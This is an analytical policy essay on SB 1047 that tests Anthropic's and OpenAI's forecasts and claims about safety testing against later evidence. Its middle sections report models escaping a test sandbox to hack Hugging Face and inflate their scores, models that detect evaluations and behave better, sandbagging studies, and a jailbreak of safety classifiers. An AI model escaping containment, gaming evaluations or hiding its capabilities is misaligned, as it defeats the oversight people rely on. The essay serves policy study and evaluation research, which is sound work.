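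The extrapolation started from figures that anyone could examine. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms were roughly doubling in efficiency every year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, which over his forecast period comes to between 32 times (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000 times (three years at the fast rate). Growth on this scale made it likely that models would improve a great deal, but senators had to rely on the study for evidence that a model would learn a particular laboratory skill.

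Lawmakers could not read the research itself. Amodei described its findings "at a very coarse level of detail", offered a private briefing to any interested U.S. senator, and said that the officials and researchers he had already briefed found the results disquieting. Neither of Anthropic's 2024 letters repeated the offer to California's lawmakers. The August letter's only evidence was one sentence about work with "biodefense experts, cyber experts, and others", which gave no results and did not describe the tests.

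Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of which steps a model can supply would also help an attacker. But a company can show sensitive results to a few cleared officials, or publish the scores and withhold the questions. Newsom received a forecast from a company that had relevant expertise, a commercial interest in how the state regulated it, and evidence he could not inspect.

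### What an outsider could have checked

Research available in August 2024 supported Anthropic's view that existing models were mostly not yet dangerous. In a RAND Corporation study published in January, teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model, and the model made no statistically significant difference to how workable their plans were. The same month, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 biologists and biology students did tasks related to making a biological threat, half with only the internet and half with GPT-4 as well. The GPT-4 group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

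The companies had also published some of their own assessments. On 8 August, thirteen days before Kwon's letter, OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model low-risk for cybersecurity, CBRN threats and autonomy. Anthropic had concluded that its Claude 3 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need stronger safeguards than they already had. Kwon could have cited OpenAI's low ratings to Wiener to support his case against the bill, although doing so would also have reminded lawmakers that the company thought the danger worth measuring.

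The evidence on cyberattacks was more worrying. In April 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of 15 known software flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7 percent without them. The results suggested that models were already useful for attacking systems whose owners had not installed updates, but much less useful for finding new flaws.

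Anthropic's claim was mainly about a trend, which nobody outside the company could check. Checking it would have required results from the same tests on successive models, and Anthropic had not published its 2023 results in a form that allowed this comparison. SB 1047's rules on test records would have helped a little. Whether the tests were reliable is a separate question.

### The critics who called the risks speculative

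Many opponents of the bill thought the risks it targeted were science fiction. Zoe Lofgren, whose letter Kwon quoted, told Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that such regulation was based on an "illusion" of existential risk.

The critics were right that no AI model had yet caused or materially enabled a catastrophe, and the best public studies in biology had found little effect. In July, Anthropic called such catastrophes "still hypothetical" and cited this as a reason not to let the state decide which precautions companies must take.

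Their argument was weaker as a forecast, though. A study of GPT-4 provides little evidence about a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power, and the bill applied only to models more expensive than almost any that existed. The complaint about existential risk was also about a larger claim than the bill depended on. Someone can doubt that AI could cause human extinction and still think it could contribute to a power grid attack that causes $500 million in damage.

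More than two years later, Ziosi (2026) and twelve co-authors wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns". Their examples were models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic. The examples are real, but they show abilities and incidents rather than catastrophes, and how much of Anthropic's forecast has come true depends on that distinction.

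### Capability, misuse and harm

People who argue about AI risk often treat evidence of dangerous capabilities, attempted misuse, or the critical harms defined in SB 1047 as evidence of one of the others. A model has a dangerous capability if, without safeguards, it could seriously help an attacker or carry out an attack itself. Attempted misuse means that someone has tried to use a model for an attack, whether or not it worked.

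A model may be dangerous even if its developer blocks every request for help with an attack, and a criminal may use a model in an attack that would have worked just as well without it. Amodei's forecast was most directly about capability, while the bill was meant to prevent harm. By early December 2026, almost sixteen months of the forecast's two-year window had passed.

### Stronger safeguards from 2025

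The two companies' decisions are the best public evidence on biological risk. In May 2025, three months before the window opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. These included classifiers (smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs) to block extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to keep sophisticated criminals from stealing the model's weights.

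Anthropic applied the stronger measures to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy requires the measures when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet established that the model is well below it. Anthropic had established this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not for Opus 4.

OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks with its own tools, as having "High" capability in biology. A model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent had reached it. In February 2026 OpenAI treated the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its releases to be treated that way,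 again without definitive evidence. By August it was treating GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, two models it was releasing in ChatGPT, as High in both fields.

Taking precautions does not show that the models were dangerous, and a company that talks about its dangerous models also advertises their power. But the precautions had drawbacks for the companies, since the classifiers use extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. They also changed the companies' basis for saying that their products were safe. In 2024 both could say that their models lacked the ability to help much with a biological weapon. After the summer of 2025 they had to rely on safeguards to stop the models from helping, at least until they could show that the models were harmless.

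In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had better security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Amodei's forecast about capability has held up well. In cyber, the models have shown the ability in practice. In biology, the companies could no longer rule it out from about the early end of his range, which is weaker evidence for his forecast.

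### Attacks that used AI

Criminals began to misuse models for serious attacks around the time Amodei had suggested. In August 2025, the first month of the window, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort money from them. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000, about a thousandth of the bill's damage threshold. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few, and that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check this account, and an outsider could have made a similar complaint about its evidence in 2024.

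Governments were slower to see a general change. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers were soon issuing security fixes at record rates, but Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September attacks had still not risen comparably.

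Two months later, on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the rise had begun (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Since September, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents, often with software that security testers had developed for legitimate work. The attackers ran it on cheap open models, or on access that resellers had obtained illegally. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

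The same findings give sceptics their best recent evidence. The NCSC wrote that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were "new or novel", and that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The agents were fast, thorough and cheap, but noisy and so easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same argument earlier in the month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He thought the danger came from old weaknesses that attackers could now find at enormous scale, and that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us".

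How reassuring this is depends on whether scale matters. Suppose a criminal group has a 1 percent chance of breaking into any organisation it attacks. With twenty attacks a year, it would succeed about once in five years. If AI agents let it carry out two thousand attacks a year, it would succeed about twenty times a year without learning any new techniques. Under the bill, a catastrophic attack on a power grid would have counted as a critical harm even if the model had used only known weaknesses, provided that the model conducted the attack itself.

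The NCSC's judgment also concerned that autumn's attacks, not the limits of the best models. A week later the agency published a post by Peter Haigh with a much more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two are compatible because attackers had so far done ordinary things quickly, partly with cheap models, while the leading developers' newest models could do more. Some of the cheap models may have cost too little to train for SB 1047 to cover them, in which case the bill would have done nothing about attacks that used them.

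### Models that left their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without an attacker directing them. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

Booth (2026) reconstructed the incident in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI had put the models in an isolated environment to measure their hacking ability. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them out, reached the internet and worked out that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test. Over a weekend they broke into its systems and took information that raised their scores. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police before it learned who was responsible. The models also coordinated through message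 boards, OpenAI staff told a security conference in August.

Some experts saw a warning about much more capable systems, while others saw bad engineering. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plant systems, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because OpenAI had left the models a connection to another service. Both readings can be right, since a stricter barrier might well have stopped these models, but OpenAI had believed that this one would. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

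The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and entered them through common weaknesses. Two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The company said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data.

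OpenAI's models got past a barrier meant to contain them so that they could cheat, while Anthropic's models used access that people had left open and acted on what they had been told about their environment. The OpenAI case is therefore much better evidence that a model can pursue a goal by means its developer never intended. The Anthropic cases mostly show how easily an ordinary mistake can turn a test into a real intrusion. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

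No one had asked the models to attack anybody, so none of this was the misuse that Amodei had forecast in August 2024. It was closer to the autonomous action that Anthropic had named in July and that Amodei had placed in the distant future in 2023. The bill also covered autonomous action, but the damage at Hugging Face was far below its threshold.

### Catastrophe on the bill's scale

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed caused no deaths and no damage approaching $500 million, and the NCSC did not report losses on that scale from the attacks it described in November. None of these disclosures involved a biological attack. Under SB 1047, even a very costly cyberattack would not have counted as a critical harm unless it hit critical infrastructure.

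The catastrophes the bill described have not happened, even though models have been growing more capable for more than a year and attackers have used them. This is the strongest point the sceptics of 2024 still have. Attackers who want to cause mass casualties may be rare, or they may lack laboratories, materials and patience more than they lack knowledge. The safeguards may also have worked. Nobody can tell from the public record which of these explanations is right, because an attack prevented by a company's classifier leaves no visible trace.

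The record also depends heavily on what companies choose to report. According to Booth, no law required OpenAI to disclose the breach at Hugging Face, and several experts told the magazine that missing details made its severity hard to judge. SB 1047 might have required OpenAI to report the breach to the Attorney General within 72 hours if it had demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Anthropic found its own three incidents only because it searched for them after a competitor's announcement.

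The forecast period has not ended either. In November 2026, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC predicted AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Those two years end in November 2028, more than a year after Amodei's window closes.

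## The feasibility of safety testing

Anthropic's forecast came from its own safety tests, and SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to run similar tests. Whether that was feasible depends on what the tests had to achieve. A company may be able to run tests but not to assure a court that its model will not help cause a catastrophe. It may also be unable to specify the right tests before training starts, when nobody has seen the model.

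In its July letter, Anthropic called a testing programme a reasonable burden, but it objected to the state deciding whether a company's tests gave enough assurance and called it "impractical" to describe every test in advance. OpenAI did not call testing infeasible in its letter.

### Running a testing programme

By July 2024 Anthropic had applied its RSP to two product launches, which showed that a company could carry out the tests on a commercial schedule. Anthropic also judged the policy "an effective means of managing the risks", but the two launches were not enough evidence for that. Neither involved a model that Anthropic thought needed stronger safeguards, so the policy had not yet been tested on a dangerous model.

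The letter did not describe the ambiguities that the first launch exposed, but a review that Anthropic published in October 2024 indicates some of the difficulties. The company had finished one set of tests three days late, and it had been unclear about where to record changes to tests that the policy included only as placeholders. It had also left some standard techniques out of certain tests, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, which might have raised the scores slightly. Weak prompting is more serious than the clerical problems, because a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities only because it was poorly prompted looks safer than it is.

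Kwon's letter for OpenAI assumed that testing worked. He wrote that federal efforts, including the voluntary commitments of July 2023, had reinforced the company's "existing practices", and he wanted federal bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute to manage the risks, which makes sense only if federal evaluators can learn something useful from tests. But he did not name OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or report any test results, so his letter is better evidence of the company's attitude to testing than of what testing could do.

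Later experience has supported both companies on this point. Even government testing before release has proved compatible with a commercial launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on 9 July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. OpenAI has also added a mandatory check on a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, which the model must pass before more of the company's staff may use it (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

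The companies have also kept rewriting the frameworks behind the tests, policies that Anthropic compared to "wet clay" in July 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its four risk levels with two thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its framework. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

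Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. One reason was that thresholds set in advance, which it had hoped would show clearly when a model had become dangerous, proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more capable models are available by the time they end.

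These revisions support Anthropic's view that companies were still learning how to write such plans. But they also loosened commitments that were becoming expensive for both companies to keep, as critics of voluntary plans had predicted. Still, neither company has stopped testing, and Anthropic was right that a developer able to train a covered model could run a programme like this.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

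The bill's testing requirements changed twice in 2024. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published a marked-up text showing the old wording and its replacement, and the August amendments changed the wording again.

| Version | What the safety and security protocol had to contain on testing |
|---|---|
| Until June 2024 | Specific tests and results sufficient for "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one |
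| June and July 2024 | Specific tests and results sufficient for "reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm |
| Enrolled bill | A testing procedure that takes "reasonable care" to evaluate whether the model poses such a risk |

The bill's early wording set a standard based on what a model could do. In July the standard changed to the risk the model posed, so a developer could release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards were good enough. Under the enrolled bill, the standard was whether the developer had tested as carefully as a reasonable company would.

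Suppose a developer runs the best tests available in 2025 and finds nothing alarming. A year later, a user finds a rare form of prompting that makes the model give precise instructions for attacking a water system. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer had promised tests "sufficient" to give assurance, and that these tests had plainly not been sufficient. Under the enrolled bill, the developer could have answered that no sensible company would have found the flaw in 2025 either. That would have been a good defence if true, but a poor one if a competitor had published the prompting method six months earlier.

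Opponents often described the July standard as stricter than it was. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), some claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause catastrophic harm, and a group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence virtually impossible. They were right about guarantees, but the bill required only reasonable assurance, which under its text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Accountants use "reasonable assurance" for the high but limited confidence they express that a company's accounts contain no serious errors.

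Auditors can give "reasonable assurance" because their profession largely agrees on how to check a set of accounts. The phrase was a problem in the bill because there was no such agreement on how to test AI models. For this reason, Anthropic objected in July to lawsuits over inadequate tests, but it did not argue that assurance was impossible.

Brookings thought the August change to reasonable care probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied that standard for centuries. Calvin, writing for the bill's sponsors, explained that the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care is still a loose test. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the amended bill, defines an unreasonable risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable".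 A judge would have had to decide what that meant by comparing the company's conduct with that of its competitors.

### How far tests can rule out a danger

A test can show that a model has an ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. If a model fails, it may be unable to do the task, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it too few tools or stopped too early.

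Safety tests can underestimate what AI models can do. In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the company's models could solve 29 percent of a set of hacking exercises of roughly high-school difficulty. In December, the non-profit Palisade Research solved 95 percent of the same set with a simple design that gave models ordinary tools, a planning step and several attempts. Some of the gain came from newer models rather than better technique. A regulator who had taken 29 percent as the limit of what AI could do on these exercises would have been badly wrong within nine months.

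The amount of computing used in a test also matters, since recent models do better when they have longer to work on a problem. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a meeting of nearly 200 researchers and officials, listed several weaknesses in the field, including tests that use only a fraction of the computing available in real deployment. An attacker with a large budget could then get better results from a model than its testers did.

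Even a perfect test record leaves some risk. If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests that a developer sends it, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, about 3,000 out of a million such requests would get through. This limit holds only if real attackers behave like the testers, and attackers have strong reasons to try other methods.

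Anthropic's experience with its classifiers shows how much the number of testers can matter. Before it used them in a product, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying and failing to find a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. In February 2025 the company put a newer version online and invited anyone to try, and within a week one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The newer version refused fewer harmless questions, which may have made it easier to beat, but the earlier expert testing still did not predict what the public would find.

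Recent measurements suggest that safeguards have improved but are not reliable enough to rule out misuse. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single attempt will defeat a model's protections against helping with chemical weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it was 1.4 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. This figure covers only part of the risk, because the company may close the account before then, and an answer that gets past the safeguards may be useless to a would-be poisoner.

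The precautions that Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2025 reflect the same limits. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that three leading developers had released models with stronger safeguards after testing could not rule out that their models would help someone create a biological weapon. The newest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), draws on more than 100 experts. It attributes the main gaps in the evidence on AI agents to the difficulty of evaluating them reliably, and notes that some failures may appear only in real use. In July, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, wrote as co-chair of a UN scientific panel that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI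 governance* (2026).

This evidence supports Anthropic's caution but does not settle the argument over the July bill. The bill never asked for a guarantee, and it let developers rely on safeguards. Anthropic's own 2025 policy, which led to the precautions for Claude Opus 4, also put the burden of doubt on the developer, which is close to what a duty of reasonable assurance would have required. Anthropic could evidently work under such a rule. Its real objection was to a state official deciding whether enough doubt remained to justify a lawsuit, and the weakness of the tests would have made that decision hard for anyone. That weakness is also a reason not to leave the decision entirely to a company that wants to release its product.

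### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. None of the 2024 letters mentioned this problem, which has since become central to the field.

In May 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. The models did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task, the kind of test most relevant to autonomous action.

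OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, found in September 2025 that recognising a test can change what a model does. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from its user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing it, and the researchers' experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model's awareness of possible testing, and the researchers could not determine how much of the improvement would last in ordinary use.

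When a model recognises a test, the damage to the results depends on what the test measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A model can easily make a test of its tendencies misleading by behaving well. It can distort a test of ability only by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could sandbag when told to, scoring worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their general scores. Models rarely sandbag unprompted in published experiments, so ability tests remain the more trustworthy evidence.

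SB 1047 depended on testing both a model's abilities and its tendencies. Whether a model could give precise instructions for a cyberattack is mainly a question of ability, and whether it would commit serious crimes with little human oversight is largely a question of tendency. A developer could have met the enrolled bill's standard of care in testing for tendencies by using the best methods available, and still have learned little about how the model would act once released.

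### Fixing the tests before training

The July bill required a developer to name its tests, and the results that would count as sufficient, before training began. Anthropic objected that training can last several months and that no company could describe all its later tests "comprehensively and reproducibly" before training starts.

The bill's sponsors accepted much of this. Calvin wrote that testing can be an iterative process and that a developer might not be able to specify its tests in advance. Under the enrolled bill, a developer still had to set out a testing procedure before training, but it could choose the specific tests later, as long as it recorded them before release.

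Later experience supports the change. On 15 August 2024, six days before Anthropic and OpenAI sent their August letters, researchers published Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The best model they tested solved 17.5 percent of them without hints. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of them given repeated attempts, and that the company's existing cyber tests had become too easy to measure the model's abilities. A developer that had written Cybench into its plan in 2024 would have needed a much harder test within eighteen months. Most training runs are shorter than that, but a developer can't know in advance which of its tests will be too easy for the new model.

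Anthropic made the July requirement sound more rigid than it was. The committee's June text let a developer modify its SSP if it had described the procedure for doing so and sent the state the new version within ten business days. A company could therefore have added a harder test halfway through training, but it could not have postponed the whole choice of tests until it had seen the model.

There was a good reason to restrict the choice of tests after training. Medical researchers register the outcome they will measure before a drug trial starts, so that they can't search the results afterwards for one that makes the drug look good. An AI company that chooses its tests after training can similarly pick ones that make a model it has already paid for look safe. The enrolled bill offered less protection against this, although an auditor or a judge could still have compared the tests the company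 ran with its published procedure. A stricter compromise would have fixed the dangers and the thresholds in advance and left the choice of exercises until later, but the companies' trouble with their own thresholds suggests that even this would have been hard to do well.

### Outside testing and the catch-22

Anthropic also thought the bill might create a catch-22 by preventing outsiders from testing a model until someone had tested it. The July letter did not cite a clause, but the bill's June text suggests one. Before "using" a model or making it available, a developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. If sending the model to outside biologists counted as using it, the company would have had to finish its assessment before the biologists could contribute. Read literally, the clause would even have stopped the company's own staff from running tests.

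A court would probably have rejected that reading, but a cautious legal department might have delayed outside testing. The enrolled bill removed the doubt by exempting uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. A trial with paying customers would not have qualified, even if the company learned something about safety from it. The word "reasonable" might also have mattered in 2026, when models broke out of badly isolated tests and into other organisations' systems. A judge could have found that such a test was not a reasonable evaluation and so was not exempt.

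Repeating another company's tests has proved harder than sharing a model. If a tester publishes its questions, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then pass without the ability or caution the test was meant to measure. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. Governments also have security reasons for secrecy, and *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August 2026 not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. A duty to keep records that outsiders could use, as in SB 1047, works only if some outsiders can see confidential material.

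In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify the outcome of companies' tests. Two years later both companies gave selected outsiders much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

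These arrangements make testing easier to check, but the companies chose the evaluators and could end their access. California law does not yet fill that gap. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, but leaves the methods to them, much as Anthropic had proposed in 2024. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out that the law does not say what makes a framework adequate, so a company could publish one that promises to do "essentially nothing" to assess these risks. The company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new version.

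In *Trust but Verify*, their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and colleagues defended the law's basic design, because companies hold much of the expertise and the state needs evidence before it can write better rules. They also thought California would have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Anthropic had suggested waiting two to three years before setting prescriptive rules, a period that could have ended as early as August 2026. Developers now have far more experience of testing than in 2024, but the 2026 safety report found that evaluations of AI agents' reliability were few and lacked common standards.

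## The cost of compliance

SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than safety tests, and each duty would have added to their compliance costs. None of the three letters gave a cost figure.

### What the letters claimed

In July, Anthropic based its claim of "a reasonable burden" on its experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had written that policy and could change it, and no compulsory auditor or state lawyer checked its work. Its experience is therefore good evidence about the cost of planning and testing, but weaker evidence about the cost of the bill's other requirements.

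By August, Anthropic thought the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It made this judgment "in light of the importance of averting catastrophic misuse", so it was weighing the cost against a benefit. Someone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely could agree with Anthropic about the cost and still find the burden too heavy.

OpenAI wrote about California's economy instead of its own expenses. Kwon predicted that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He also quoted Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He did not link these predictions to any particular duty in the bill, which makes them hard to assess, since a company has reason to leave only if leaving would save it money.

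### Where the money would have gone

Part of the cost of compliance was staff time. The bill the California Legislature passed required a developer to make senior staff responsible for compliance, review its SSP every year, and give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. The developer had to send monthly updates to each person who used the channel, report to its directors quarterly, and keep records for seven years. Its chief technology officer or someone more senior also had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's first use and explain how they had verified it.

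SB 1047's testing requirements would have added less to the leading developers' costs than its recordkeeping requirements, because those developers already tested their models. The new expense would have been recording the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keeping those records until five years after the model left the market. Nobody could confidently estimate the cost of the yearly audit in 2024, because the practice was so new.

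Security was probably the most expensive requirement, and none of the letters discussed its cost. The bill tied the level of protection to the model's risks, but a serious defence against foreign intelligence services takes specialised engineers and slows down everyone who works with the model.

Incident reports cost little to write, but the 72-hour deadline makes reporting more expensive because a company needs engineers and lawyers available at any time to decide whether an event has "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm.

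Delay could easily cost more than any of this paperwork. If a company has spent $1 billion on training and pays 10 percent a year for its capital, each month that the model sits unused costs it about $8 million, before counting customers lost to competitors. The bill did not impose a waiting period, so the length of any delay would have depended on what the tests found and whether the Attorney General went to court.

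Legal risk is the hardest cost to estimate. If a company with a $100 million model had a 1 percent chance each year of receiving the maximum fine for a first violation, the expected cost would be $100,000 a year. Damages after a catastrophe could be thousands of times larger, though much of that liability may have existed without the bill.

### Who would have paid

The bill applied to a model only if its training passed both a computing test and a cost test. In 2024 the two tests roughly matched. For example, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours on a leading chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. A chip that did three times as much work for the same price would cut the cost to about $46 million, below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the model would not be covered.

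Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, thought the thresholds would soon be obsolete. In a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, the interviewer claimed that the bill's parameters would have covered a Macintosh G4, a desktop computer from 1999. At roughly a billion operations a second, a G4 would have needed about three billion years to perform 10^26 operations. The worry about computing thresholds was reasonable, but the $100 million minimum addressed most of it, because cheaper computing could not bring small companies under the bill.

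A company also had to know which expenses counted. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study on the California Chamber of Commerce's website, repeated Midha's questions about data, salaries, human feedback, earlier training runs and the cost of a base model. The enrolled bill settled several of them by counting only computing power, at average cloud prices when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". It was less clear about abandoned runs and later stages of training. Researchers were still proposing accounting standards in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025). These doubts mattered to a company spending $90 million on a model but not to one spending $5 million. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning similarly spared most companies that adapted other people's models.

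Later laws used revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first defined large developers by computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment replaced that test with the one in SB 53, which is more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The choice matters most for a young company with billions of dollars from investors and no sales. Under SB 1047, it would have had the full set of duties as soon as it trained a large enough model. Under a revenue test, it avoids the heavier ones until its revenue passes $500 million.

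### An illustrative sum

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a non-profit that favours stricter AI rules, describes a hypothetical compliance team of five: three legal and operations staff on €200,000 a year each and two specialist testers on about €425,000 each. The testers' pay comes from an Anthropic job advertisement, the highest salary The Future Society could find. At these salaries, the team would cost about €1.45 million ($1.6 million) for a full year.

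The larger team in the table has twenty people in the same proportions and costs $6.3 million. The remaining $3.7 million is an assumed budget for auditors, outside testers and lawyers.

| Compliance effort | Yearly cost | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | $1.6 million | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Twenty people plus outside help | $10 million | 10% | 1% |

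Anthropic's word "feasible" looks right for a company spending $1 billion, which could pay for the larger effort with a tiny fraction of its computing budget. The same effort is a serious expense for a company that has only just crossed the threshold. The company also pays this cost every year that the model stays in use, but pays for the training run only once. Over three years, the larger team would cost 30 percent as much as a $100 million training run.

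Two things reduce the cost. A company with several covered models can use one team for all of them, and a company with a safety framework already employs many of these people. The law's extra cost is only what the company would not have spent without it.

### What published estimates add

The Future Society concluded that the cost of compliance would be negligible. Its estimate was for a 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, which would have required risk testing, outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it estimated a cost of about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of the investment.

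That percentage depends heavily on what the cost is compared with. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys all its chips and other hardware, for an investment of almost €2 billion. SB 1047 measured the cost of training by the price of renting the same computing power. €1.4 million is about 1.5 percent of a $100 million training run, or about twenty times the published percentage. The estimate covered only work that the draft would have added to companies' existing practice, and it left out security and legal exposure.

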